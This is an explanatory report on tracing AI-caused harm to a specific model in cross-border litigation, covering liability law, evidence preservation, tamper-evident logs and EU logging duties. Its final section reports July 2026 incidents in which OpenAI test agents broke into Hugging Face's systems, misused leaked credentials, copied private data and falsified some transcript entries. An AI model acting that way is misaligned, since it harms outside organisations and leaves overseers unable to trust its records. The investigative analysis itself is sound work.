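# Proving which AI model caused a harm in cross-border legal disputes

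## What has to be proved, and against whom

When an AI system contributes to an injury, a financial loss or a security breach, anyone seeking compensation has to prove which model produced the harmful output, who was running it and how the output led to the damage. If the model's maker, the computers that ran it and the victim are in different countries, the claimant also has to work out which court can hear the case, which country's law applies and how to get records held abroad. Lawyers already face such questions in cases over defective drugs and polluted rivers. AI makes them harder because one product may use several models, some of which leave no record with their makers.

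### The clinic case

In a hypothetical case, a clinic in Portugal uses a triage assistant, a program that suggests how urgently a patient needs treatment and what treatment to give. A German firm sells the assistant, which is not itself an AI model. It forwards each question to one of four models, A to D, and displays the model's answer under the firm's brand. One day it displays a 200-token answer, about a paragraph or two, that contains a wrong dose. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit of text a language model produces at each step.) Clinic staff edit the text, someone gives the dose, and it injures the patient. The German firm blames model A, but A's provider denies it.

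A model is a trained AI program. Its weights, the numbers learned in training, determine how it responds and which model it is. A provider develops a model or supplies it to others. A deployer uses a model in a product, service or operation; the German firm is one, and arguably so is the clinic. Models A and B are closed, meaning that their providers keep the weights private and answer requests over the internet. Every answer passes through the provider's machines and may leave a log there, recording details such as the time, account and model version. A's provider, an American company, also watermarks A's output by placing a statistical pattern in the text as A generates it, detectable later with a secret key. C and D are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Here, hosting companies in Asia run them, so the makers of C and D never see the clinic's question and have no record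 of it.

Even the name "model A" is too imprecise for a court, because a provider may replace a model's weights, and so create a new version, without changing the product's name. If A's provider did this a week after the injury, anyone who puts the same question to A today is testing a different version from the one that may have answered the clinic.

### Output to model, model to deployer, output to harm

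A claim that traces the injury back to A's provider has three links, and each can hold even if the others fail. The link between the output and the model requires proof that a particular version of A wrote the answer. The link between the model and the deployer requires proof that the call to A came from the German firm's assistant, not from another user of A. The link between the output and the harm requires proof that this answer, and not something else, injured the patient.

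Suppose a nurse pasted the question into a consumer chatbot that also runs on A, then copied the reply into the patient's file. A watermark test finds A's pattern. A wrote the answer that injured the patient, but the German firm had nothing to do with it. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between attribution to a model, to a service and to a user. The review covers images and video but not the detection of AI-written text, so its distinction applies to a paragraph about dosage but its performance figures do not. A fingerprint, meaning features of a model's behaviour or outputs that distinguish it from other models, may identify a family of generators. An authenticated service record can narrow that to one deployment. In the clinic's case, a fingerprint might lead an investigator to "A or something derived from A" and a log to "the German firm's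 account", but neither would identify the person responsible, because people share accounts, intruders take them over, and the person who publishes a file may not have generated it.

An output may be impossible to link to a model because nobody kept it. In August 2025 doctors published the case of a 60-year-old man who had arrived in an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations after three months on a diet that included sodium bromide he had bought online. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that he had bromism, a syndrome caused by long overexposure to bromide. The patient attributed the diet to ChatGPT. His doctors had no copy of the conversation, and The Jerusalem Post quotes them as saying they would "never be able to know with certainty" what the output was. Although the illness and the poison were clear and the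 patient had named the service, there was no text to match to any version of any model. The missing text also weakens the link to the harm, since nobody can check whether the chatbot recommended eating bromide or mentioned it in some other connection.

*Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation suit in the US state of Georgia, failed even though no forensic test was needed to identify whose system had produced the words. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused a man named Walters of embezzlement. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) recounts that the journalist knew within an hour and a half of further research that the summary was untrue. The court gave judgment for OpenAI in May 2025 on three independent grounds, which Tedone (2026) sets out in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*: a reasonable reader in the journalist's position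 would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown fault, and he could not show recoverable damages. Only the third ground is strictly about the harm, so a claimant who can prove which system produced an output must still meet the law's other requirements.

In the clinic, the staff's edit puts the link from output to harm in doubt. The model may have written the wrong dose and the staff left it in, or the model may have had it right and someone mistyped. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a tool that 16 primary care clinics in Kenya used in 2024. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records and found actively harmful recommendations from the model in 115, of which 67 reached the final notes. Clinicians therefore kept roughly four in ten harmful suggestions out of the record, so a court cannot assume that the patient received what the model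 wrote. It also cannot assume that the error began with the model, because in 118 encounters the risk was in the clinician's own first notes and the final notes removed it.

### Which defendant needs which proof

The patient does not always have to prove all three links. One example is a claim against the German firm under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A firm that sells software under its own name counts as the manufacturer and is liable for a defective component that it built in. The patient must prove that the assistant was defective, that there was damage and that the defect caused it (with some help from presumptions in hard cases), but need not prove which of the four models wrote the answer. The firm also remains liable despite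 the staff's edit, provided the defect was still a cause, because a third party's act or omission does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person.

A claim against A's provider is much harder, since the maker of a component is liable only where that component made the product defective, so the claimant must prove that A produced the output. The German firm would need the same proof if it compensated the patient and then tried to recover the money from A's provider, which the directive allows it to attempt under national law. The dispute over model A is therefore mostly between companies. The firm also has a motive to blame A or B, which have companies behind them. If the makers of C and D released them outside any commercial activity, the directive does not apply to those models, and the firm could not use it to recover from their makers. A court should consider that motive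 when it weighs the firm's evidence against A.

When several companies contributed to a harm, someone also has to divide the blame among them. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) gives a medical example in which a user asks a health chatbot a neutral question and gets dangerous misinformation. The causes include the decision about when the model should decline to answer, the model's tendency to make things up, and the choice to deploy it in a high-risk setting. None of them can be traced to a single parameter or configuration decision. The paper models its remedy on the American Superfund scheme for cleaning up polluted sites, which makes each contributor liable for its share unless it proves otherwise. Under the EU directive, by contrast, companies liable for the same damage can each owe the patient the whole sum, and they settle the shares among themselves afterwards.

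Intuition may also affect how courts divide responsibility. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports how ordinary people assigned causes in AI harm cases. Participants gave the developer a strong causal role and, as a result, blamed the user less. When the researchers split the AI system into a language model and the agentic tool around it, participants judged the tool more causal. Judges may reason differently from survey participants, but the study's premise that legal causation often rests on common sense is fair. If it holds, a court may judge the German firm's assistant more harshly than the model behind it.

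Legislators have not settled who should be liable when AI causes harm. The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new ones, while the centre-right said the EU's AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). In the United States, a bipartisan group of senators wants civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

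### Burden, standard and error

The burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In Germany, each side must prove the facts that the rule in its favour depends on, and it loses if doubt about an essential one remains after all the evidence, according to the European Judicial Network's *Taking of evidence*. A's provider therefore only has to leave enough doubt about whether A wrote the answer, and does not have to show that B, C or D did.

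The standard of proof is how convinced a court must be before it accepts a fact, and it varies by country. English civil courts ask whether the fact is more likely than not. German courts require a degree of certainty that silences remaining doubt for practical purposes without excluding it, according to the European Judicial Network, and even a high probability is not sufficient alone. Cross Channel Lawyers' *Standard of proof in German civil litigation* describes the test as whether the judge is personally and fully convinced. In Portugal, according to the European e-Justice Portal, the judge weighs most evidence freely on the basis of "judicious belief", which also has no numerical threshold. If all the evidence together made it 70% probable that A wrote the clinic's answer, an English judge would find that A wrote it, but a German judge very probably would not.

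Technical tests inform this judgment, and they err in two ways. The false positive rate is how often a test reports a match when there is none; in the clinic's case, a false positive attributes another model's answer to A. The false negative rate is how often the test misses a real match, which would let A's provider escape responsibility. The two rates alone do not tell a court how far to trust a match. Jia and colleagues give an example in which 1% of files are synthetic, and a detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the genuine ones. Out of 10,000 files, the detector flags 90 of the 100 synthetic files and 99 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so only about 48% of its 189 flags are correct.

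The detector in that example has a likelihood ratio of 90, meaning it is ninety times as likely to flag a synthetic file as a genuine one. The probability that a flag is correct also depends on how likely the file was to be synthetic before the test. The clinic's answer came from one of four models. If each was equally likely beforehand, about 97% of the matches from a test for A with the same error rates would be correct. A's provider will therefore contest the assumed starting probability as well as the test, for instance by pointing to the nurse's phone.

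### What the border adds

The forum is the court or tribunal that hears the dispute. Within the EU, a claimant can sue a company in the country where it is domiciled. FIDH's *Under what conditions will an EU Member State court recognize jurisdiction?* gives the example of South Africans who sued Cape plc, a British company that had worked with asbestos in South Africa, in England in the late 1990s. For a tort, a civil wrong outside contract, the claimant can instead sue in the place of the harmful event. The EU's Court of Justice decided in *Bier v Mines de Potasse d'Alsace* that this means either the place of the event that caused the damage or the place of the damage itself. Later cases exclude places where the victim suffers only financial loss as a consequence, as *Jurisdiction in tort claims for non-physical harm under Brussels 2012, Article 7(2)* recounts. The patient can therefore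 sue the German firm in Germany or Portugal. Whether a Portuguese court can hear a claim against A's American provider depends mostly on Portugal's own rules.

The court then has to choose a law, which need not be its own. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2007), known as Rome II, tort claims generally fall under the law of the country where the damage occurs, wherever the event that caused it took place. For the clinic, that country is Portugal. For product liability, the first choice is the law of the victim's country of residence, if the product was on the market there, so Spanish law might apply if the clinic injured a Spanish tourist. The regulation doesn't cover defamation, so other rules would determine the law for a cross-border version of the Walters claim.

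Rome II also applies the law that governs the claim to presumptions and the burden of proof, but leaves other questions of evidence and procedure to the court's own law. A German court hearing the patient's case would apply Portuguese law on the burden of proof and gather evidence under German rules. The regulation does not mention the standard of proof. A court that regards the standard as procedure will apply its own, so the choice between Lisbon and Munich could decide whether the same log and watermark test are enough.

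Some disputes may be decided outside national courts. If the contract between the German firm and A's provider contains an arbitration clause, private arbitrators will decide which model wrote the answer. The two companies may also have chosen in advance the law that governs claims between them, which Rome II permits between commercial parties as long as the choice does not prejudice anyone else's rights. The patient agreed to neither the clause nor the choice of law and stays in the national courts. An interstate court such as the International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states, so it would be involved only if, for example, Portugal accused another government of using a model to attack its hospitals.

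The records are spread across several countries, whichever forum hears the case. The patient's file, with the staff's edits, is in Portugal. The German firm may have a record of where its assistant sent the question. A's provider holds its logs and watermark key in the United States. If the question went to C or D, the only other record is with a hosting company in Asia that has no contract with the clinic and may have no reason to keep it.

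## Preserving the evidence and reading the logs

Every company in the clinic case deletes records on its own schedule, and A's provider can retire a model version at any time. The patient's lawyer therefore has to have the records preserved before anyone argues about courts or applicable law.

### The first steps

The lawyer first sends preservation demands, letters asking companies to keep specified records and suspend any automatic deletion that would reach them. These go to the clinic, the German firm, the providers of A and B, and the hosting companies that run C and D. Writing only about model A would prejudge the question, since the records of B, C and D may rule those models out. Each letter should give the time of the answer with its time zone, the account if known, and a list of the records to keep. Compelling a foreign company takes a court order, but a company that has received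 a letter can no longer plead that it didn't know the records mattered.

For the list, the lawyer can draw on Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, who catalogue the traces an AI system leaves. They sort the traces into seven stages: governance and quality assurance, data acquisition, data preparation, model development, model integration, deployment, and use. They don't order the stages, because evidence of an event in one stage may lie in another. For the clinic's case, the useful traces from the deployment stage are configuration files, which hold the addresses and access keys that connect the German firm's assistant to each model. The use stage produces inputs, outputs, logs and billing records, and the billing records may be the only evidence if the model is inaccessible. The governance stage produces version histories and test results, which an expert can use to date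 a change in the system.

Staeves and colleagues advise investigators to start with these ordinary documents and usually to leave the model itself until last, because no reliable method exists for analysing it. They tried their catalogue on the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation of a crash involving an Uber self-driving test car. Of the 30 AI-related items in the public file, 26 fell under governance and quality assurance, mostly company policies, and none was a trained model. This fits their advice, but one car crash is not enough to establish that the catalogue is complete for a medical chatbot.

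The lawyer's expert next copies whatever the patient and the clinic hold, and computes a cryptographic hash of each file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing one digit of the dose gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code under a modern hash function. If the other side's expert computes the same code two years later, the file has not changed. The hash is not evidence of earlier events. If the staff edited the answer on 3 March and the expert hashed the file on 10 March, the expert still needs the record system's edit history to recover the original. The copies should be exports of the original text, because a watermark test depends on the exact tokens, which retyping may change.

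From then on the expert keeps a chain of custody, a list of everyone who has held the evidence, when they received it, what they did with it and its hash at each handover. In the clinic's case, the IT manager exports the patient's file and records its hash. The expert recomputes the hash when the file arrives, stores that copy untouched and works on another.

Afroze's *Governing Algorithmic Evidence* extends the idea to the processing inside an AI system, with a "computational chain of custody" that runs from the raw input to the output and includes the model version and its settings. Afroze proposes that courts exclude AI-generated evidence if the party relying on it cannot produce this record. The rule suits a face-recognition match that the police offer as proof. It would work badly in the clinic's case, where the AI output is the alleged cause of the injury. There, the patient relies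 on the output but never had the logs, so excluding it would benefit the company that failed to keep them.

### Keeping the weights

The model is among the first things to preserve, even though an expert may analyse it last. The expert may want to test the clinic's question on the version that answered it, and no court order can bring back weights that the provider has destroyed. The letter to A's provider should ask it to keep the exact weights, a hash of the weight files, and the record that connects that hash to the version name in its logs. The letter should also cover the software that splits text into tokens, the default settings, and any filters on inputs and outputs, because the same weights can give different answers if any of these change.

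At this stage the provider does not have to show anyone the weights, so it has little ground to object that they are a trade secret. Storage is also a weak objection, because a trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Keeping an old version ready to run costs more, since it needs the right software and hardware.

For C and D, the public weights are not enough, because the hosting company may have run a compressed or modified copy. The lawyer should ask the host for the hash of the file it loaded.

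If A's provider replies that the weights are gone, the lawyer should ask how and when it deleted them. Staeves and colleagues don't include retiring a system in their seven stages, but they note that it leaves traces such as deletion logs, records of expired backups and certificates of destruction. A court could use these to see whether the provider deleted the weights before or after the letter.

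### What a log must hold

For any AI-generated text in evidence, Afroze would require a record of the model version, the complete prompt, the exact output, and the settings that control randomness. These settings include the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, and the seed, the number the software uses to generate its random choices. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a design for recording what AI systems do so that investigators can rely on the record later, adds hashes of the model version and every response the model received from a tool. To connect the answer to the German firm, the log must also include the time and the account.

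| Log entry | What it should hold in the clinic's case | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version | A dated version name or a hash of the weights, not just "model A" | The expert tests a successor |
| Time | Start and end of the request, with the time zone | Nobody can match the firm's log to the provider's |
| Account | The access key that the assistant used | The nurse's own chatbot query passes for the firm's |
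| Input | The whole question, with any earlier conversation and attached documents | A mistake in the question looks like a mistake in the answer |
| System instructions | The firm's standing instructions to the model, for example on units of dose | The firm's error looks like the model's |
| Settings | Temperature, seed and length limit | A re-run uses different conditions |
| Tool calls | Each query to a drug database, and the reply | A wrong dose in the database looks like the model's invention |
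| Output | The exact text, before the clinic's staff edited it | Nobody can separate the model's error from the staff's |

Even a log with all eight entries may not let an expert reproduce the answer, because a model can give different outputs to identical inputs. The log still records the conditions under which the model produced the answer.

Some systems also record a model's written reasoning. Sardianos and colleagues keep this reasoning in the file but give it no weight as evidence of cause, because research has found that models' explanations do not reliably match what determined their behaviour. If model A's reasoning cites a clinical guideline for the dose, the expert still has to check whether the guideline was in the input.

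### Names that hide the model

Many logs record only a product name. Suppose the German firm's assistant requests "model-a-latest", and A's provider switches that name to a newer version after 9 March. The firm's log shows the same name on 3 March and 10 March, although two different models answered. Providers often return the exact version name with the answer, which is better evidence than the requested name, but a firm that logs only the requested name doesn't keep it.

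Even the returned name may stay the same when the provider changes the model. Sardianos and colleagues regard this silent drift as a serious obstacle, and would make no causal claim based on re-running a model if the investigator cannot show that today's version is the one that caused the harm.

Routers cause a different error. A router is a program that chooses which model answers each request, perhaps by cost, difficulty or how busy each model is. Suppose the router in the German firm's assistant picks A, A fails to respond within ten seconds, and the router sends the question to C instead. If the software writes its log entry when the router first picks a model, the entry lists A, and the firm blames A in good faith. A reliable log has an entry for each attempt and another for the answer the clinic saw.

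A's provider may have its own router that sends easy questions to a smaller model under the same product name. The German firm's log cannot show this, so the preservation demand should ask both companies to keep their routing decisions for this request as well as their general routing rules.

Billing records are an easy way to check which model wrote the answer. If A's provider charged the firm for about 200 output tokens at the minute in question, that is evidence that A wrote the answer. If the provider charged for none, A probably didn't. Models also split text into tokens differently, so the same paragraph might be 200 tokens for A and 215 for C. A matching count is weak evidence by itself, because other answers have the same length.

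### A hash chain in three entries

An ordinary log is a file that its owner can edit. In a hash-chained log, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so a later edit leaves a trace. The table shows three entries from the German firm's log, with invented four-character hashes (real ones often have 64 characters).

| Entry | Content | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
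| 1 | 10:02, model A answered a question about a rash | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:05, model C answered the patient's question | 7c1e | 92ab |
| 3 | 10:09, model B answered a question about a fever | 92ab | e430 |

The software computes the hash of entry 1 from its content. It then copies that hash, 7c1e, into entry 2 and computes entry 2's hash from its content and the copied hash. Entry 3 works the same way, so its hash, e430, depends on everything before it.

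Suppose someone at the firm changes "model C" to "model A" in entry 2. The hash of entry 2 changes from 92ab to, say, 51d7, but entry 3 still contains 92ab, so anyone who recomputes the codes will find the mismatch. The forger can hide the change by also replacing the code in entry 3 and recomputing that entry's hash, which might become 08f3. The forged chain is then consistent, and the only way to expose it is to compare its final code with a copy of the old one, e430, that the firm could not alter, for example because it had sent the code to an outsider that evening. A match proves that nobody has altered the entries since the final code left the firm's control.

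It also exposes the deletion of entry 2 after the outsider received the code, because entry 3 would refer to a missing entry. It does not reveal that the software failed to write an entry in the first place. If the firm's system had not recorded the patient's question, by accident or by design, the fever entry would have directly followed the rash entry and contained 7c1e. Every code would match, and the log would have no trace of model C at 10:05.

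Sequence numbers reveal missing log entries only if something other than the system that writes the log assigns them. Suppose the logging software records only the first and third of three requests. If it numbers entries as it writes them, they will be 1 and 2, with no gap. If a separate gateway numbers every request before the logging software sees it, the entries will be 1 and 3, and the missing 2 shows that the gateway received a request the log omits.

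### Recording against a dishonest recorder

HANSARD builds on that idea and assumes that the suspects produce the record. This is true in the clinic's case, where the German firm's log would support its own claim against A's provider. HANSARD places recording programs, called witnesses, at five points an AI system must pass through to act: calling a model, calling a tool, sending a message to another AI agent (a system that acts with some independence), writing to memory, and delegating a task. Each witness numbers and chains its entries and signs them with a key in protected hardware. It also continuously publishes a summary code to a public register that allows additions but no changes.

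Before the system goes into operation, the deployer signs and publishes a list of what it will record. A tribunal can then tell records that the deployer never undertook to collect from records that have gone missing, which matters when it decides whether to hold their absence against the deployer.

The completeness guarantee covers only the points that a witness monitors. If the nurse asked a chatbot on a private phone, the numbering in the firm's logs would have no gap, because the question would never have passed through the firm's system.

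Sardianos and colleagues also limit what investigators may claim at each level of evidence. An account reconstructed from an ordinary log is E0 and can only suggest hypotheses. A sealed log with proofs of integrity and completeness is E1 and supports a description of what the system recorded. To claim causation, investigators need E2, which adds re-runs of the event with parts removed. To name a responsible company or person, they need E3, which requires independent witnesses under separate control, such as the German firm and A's provider. Under this scheme, the firm's unsealed log could never prove a case against A's provider. Courts are less strict, and a German judge may find an ordinary business log convincing after weighing it with the other evidence.

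The scheme also deals with a defence that may become common as companies combine models. Suppose the assistant sends the question to A and C at once and displays whichever answer arrives first, and both give the same wrong dose. Without A, C's answer would have caused the injury anyway, and A could stand in for C in the same way, so each company can argue that its model made no difference. HANSARD's measure compares the effect of removing everything with the effects of removing one part at a time:

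ρ = (v(all) − sum of v(each alone)) / v(all)

Here v is the fall in the probability of the harm when investigators replay the event without that part. Removing only A or only C changes nothing, so each has v = 0. Removing both prevents the injury, so v(all) = 1 and ρ = 1. The two models together produced the harm, though neither was decisive. If instead C had rewritten A's draft and the error needed both steps, removing either would prevent the injury, and ρ would be (1 − 2) / 1 = −1. Investigators can run this calculation only if the log has an entry for every model that took part.

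Nobody has tested the HANSARD design as a working system. The paper does not establish whether recording at all five points is practical in a busy service, or how the measure behaves when some parts duplicate each other and others work in sequence.

### The AI Act's logging duties

The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep some logs, though far fewer than HANSARD would. High-risk systems include certain sensitive uses and AI in products that need safety approval. Under Article 12, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 12*, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to spotting risks or substantial modifications and to monitoring the system in use.

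The article sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as face recognition. Those logs must include the times of use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The article doesn't explicitly require a triage assistant's logs to include the model version, prompt or output. A lawyer could argue that the assistant's functioning isn't traceable unless the log identifies which of four models answered, but the firm could dispute this.

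Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months (activeMind.legal, *Article 19*), and Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers (European Commission, *Article 26*). Other laws may change this period, particularly data protection law, which matters when logs contain patients' details. The Act uses "provider" more broadly than this report has so far in the clinic case, and includes a company that sells an AI system under its own name. The German firm is therefore the system's provider, and the clinic is the deployer. If the logs are stored on the German firm's servers, the clinic may have none to keep.

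The American company behind A only supplies a component, so these duties do not apply to it unless it also provides a high-risk system. But the amended Act requires the company to agree in writing with the German firm on the information and technical access the firm needs to comply. The firm could use that contract to secure A's version records.

Six months is short for litigation, because the EU's product liability directive gives an injured person three years to start proceedings. A patient who first consults a lawyer eight months after the injury may find that everyone has lawfully deleted the logs. Sardianos and colleagues suggest keeping the hashes for years and the contents for less time. That saves storage and protects privacy, but a hash is useful only if somebody still has the text to compare with it. Companies may not keep logs for even six months. The IAPP, an association of privacy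 professionals, observes in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that mid-sized firms often have retention policies but lack proof that these cover the AI system in question, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

### When the duties begin, and for whom

The high-risk logging duties do not yet apply. Afroze and much of the older guidance give the original start date of 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties in July 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency patient triage. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product safety laws in Annex I, and the National Law Review gives medical devices as an example. An assistant that sorts patients and also suggests treatment could fall under either annex.

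For the product group, the Commission can also limit Articles 12 and 19 where product safety law already gives equivalent protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify how. That power does not cover Article 26, which contains the deployer's duty.

Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. One unit sold before then exempts later units of the same type and model. If the German firm already sells its assistant, it may therefore never have to keep logs under the Act. Lawyers will dispute whether replacing one of the four models is a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

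The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, can order the companies it directly supervises to retain data and documents. It may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so an injured patient can't rely on the Office for evidence in a damages claim.

Technical standards should eventually settle some of what the Act leaves open. ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI system logging, defines common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that it had reached the final draft stage. iTeh's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives June 2027 as the planned publication date of the European version, less than six months before the first logging duties begin. A companion European draft, EN 18229-1, refers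 to ISO/IEC 24970 and applies logging to the AI Act. According to VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, it covers how to choose which events to log and what to tell deployers about logging. Until these standards are final, an expert can cite the drafts as a sign of good practice but not as a rule that the German firm broke.

Many people and companies in AI harm cases will remain outside the logging duties even after 2028. An ordinary consumer chatbot is not usually a high-risk system, so Article 12 does not require the company behind it to log the nurse's question. The Act also exempts individuals from a deployer's obligations when their use of AI is purely personal, as it was for the man who asked ChatGPT about his diet. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), systems released under free and open-source licences are exempt too, unless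 they are high-risk or fall under the Act's prohibitions or transparency rules. The German firm therefore cannot use that exemption for a high-risk assistant just because C and D are free to download. The hosting companies in Asia only run the models for the firm, and whether they keep a record of the patient's question depends mainly on their contract with the firm and their own country's law.

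## How intrusions disclosed in July 2026 were traced to particular models

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. Both companies published much of their evidence, so readers can follow how investigators traced a harmful act to a particular model. In the clinic's case, everyone knows whose product displayed the wrong dose, and the dispute is over which model wrote it. OpenAI's victim, by contrast, initially knew neither which model was responsible nor who was running it.

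### From 16 to 21 July

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced an intrusion into its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials (passwords and access keys) the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The speed and number of the actions convinced them that the attacker was itself a system of AI agents, but they wrote that "We do not know which model powered the attacker's agents". They could not tell whether it was a hosted model or an open-weight one. A command that reaches a server comes with a network address and perhaps a credential, but nothing in it identifies the model that wrote it.

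On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its own data. Two days later, according to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool alerted the company to odd activity on accounts for Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI ran for internal research. Staff traced the activity to runs of ExploitGym, a test of models' hacking ability, and began stopping the runs, but they had no reason yet to connect the activity with Hugging Face.

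On 20 July, OpenAI's staff asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials found in files they had preserved from an account at an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". They learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the intrusion. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this as the moment when OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face added that its own investigation had also found the Organization 1 account and OpenAI's Artifactory hostname, the machine's name on the network. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly the next day.

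### What each match was worth

A matching credential is stronger evidence when fewer people could have had it. OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, where anyone could have found them. They took others from inside Hugging Face's production systems, and few people besides the intruder would have held those. OpenAI describes the two replaced credentials as ones that Hugging Face knew an attacker had taken, which suggests but doesn't prove that they came from the production systems.

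The hostname was better evidence because it pointed to a company. An unrelated intruder would have had little reason to use the name of a machine in OpenAI's research network. But the hostname could also have appeared in Hugging Face's records if an outsider had broken into OpenAI and attacked from there, or if someone who knew the name had planted it. It also fit every model OpenAI was running in that environment, so it could not distinguish between them.

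The shared account was weaker evidence than it looks because its login details had leaked. The agents found them on 9 July in a public archive of pasted text, where someone else could also have found them. The timing strengthens the evidence, because OpenAI's agents used the account from 9 to 13 July and the break-in at Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July.

A court should not treat the credentials and the account as independent findings, because OpenAI found the credentials among the account's files. A single coincidence, that a stranger and OpenAI's agents had both used the leaked login, would explain both matches. Suppose, with invented figures, that each match is 100 times more probable if OpenAI's agents were the intruder than if they were not. Two independent matches would have a combined likelihood ratio of 10,000, but the ratio for these two is much closer to 100. The hostname adds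 more than a second credential would, because the same coincidence would not explain it. The German firm's evidence against model A could have the same flaw if one program writes both its request log and its monthly usage report.

Once OpenAI knew where to look, it had better evidence than matches, because its own records contained the agents' actions. Its technical report gives times to the minute for many of them, including actions inside Hugging Face. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* had pointed out that the companies' first accounts differed materially on how the intruder got in. OpenAI's later report describes both versions as steps in one attack, so the first accounts were probably incomplete rather than in conflict. Hugging Face published its own detailed timeline on 27 July, but OpenAI contributed to it, so a court could not treat it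 as a fully independent check.

### Dividing the acts between two models

OpenAI identified the models more precisely over five weeks. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) attributed the intrusion to "a combination of OpenAI models", including GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and a more capable pre-release model. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying "we mentioned two of them", which left open whether others were involved. A week after the announcement, OpenAI described the pre-release model as an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. Its technical report of 26 August names only these two models and attributes particular acts to each.

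According to that report, the internal model carried out the main break-in at Hugging Face and reached its private code, messaging platform and cloud accounts. Sol played a smaller part. One Sol agent tested leaked user credentials and created a repository, and another ran code on a Hugging Face server and collected temporary credentials. A third copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one, and a fourth read ten rows of a protected dataset used for evaluating models. Anyone whose information was in the copied rows would have a complaint about Sol, even though the internal model did most of the damage. Sol was also running without some of the safeguards applied to customers' requests, so telling a court only that "GPT-5.6 Sol" did it would be misleading.

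An outside check supports this division between models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal model and about 5% on Sol, and does not rule out a small contribution from other models.

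The researchers' main evidence was 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used an improvised message board, 1,074 from the internal model and 122 from Sol. To test whether transcripts were missing, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This check would probably have exposed a large batch of withheld transcripts, but it could not detect a transcript attributed to the wrong model. The researchers had no access to the internal model, so they could not compare the transcripts with fresh output from it.

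OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered, supplied the data and had the right to redact non-public information. METR saw no sign that the company had redacted the transcripts, but many lacked small pieces of activity, and about 7% contained entries that the agents had falsified, apparently in small tests. There were over a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read by hand in the time available, so the researchers delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out that it misled them. In litigation, the other side would object that GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models under suspicion and had helped to analyze the evidence.

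The internal model has no public name, which would make it hard to identify in a contract or a judgment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls it "Internal Model 1", and METR's report calls it "HPIM", for highly persistent internal model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page with entries up to September, still describes the model mainly responsible only as an internal research model. None of these labels is tied to a published hash of the weights. A different internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's forthcoming Astra, was also active inside the company's systems on 19 July. OpenAI does not attribute the Hugging Face intrusion to that model, but an investigator who knew only the company and the month could easily have confused the two.

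OpenAI preserved the weights. It reported that it had shut down the model family and locked its weights by 23 July. On 29 July it found another checkpoint, a set of weights saved during training. It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage and removed available copies from their original locations. OpenAI would therefore have the weights if a court ordered it to produce them, but for the time being nobody outside the company could re-run the model.

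### The four Claude incidents

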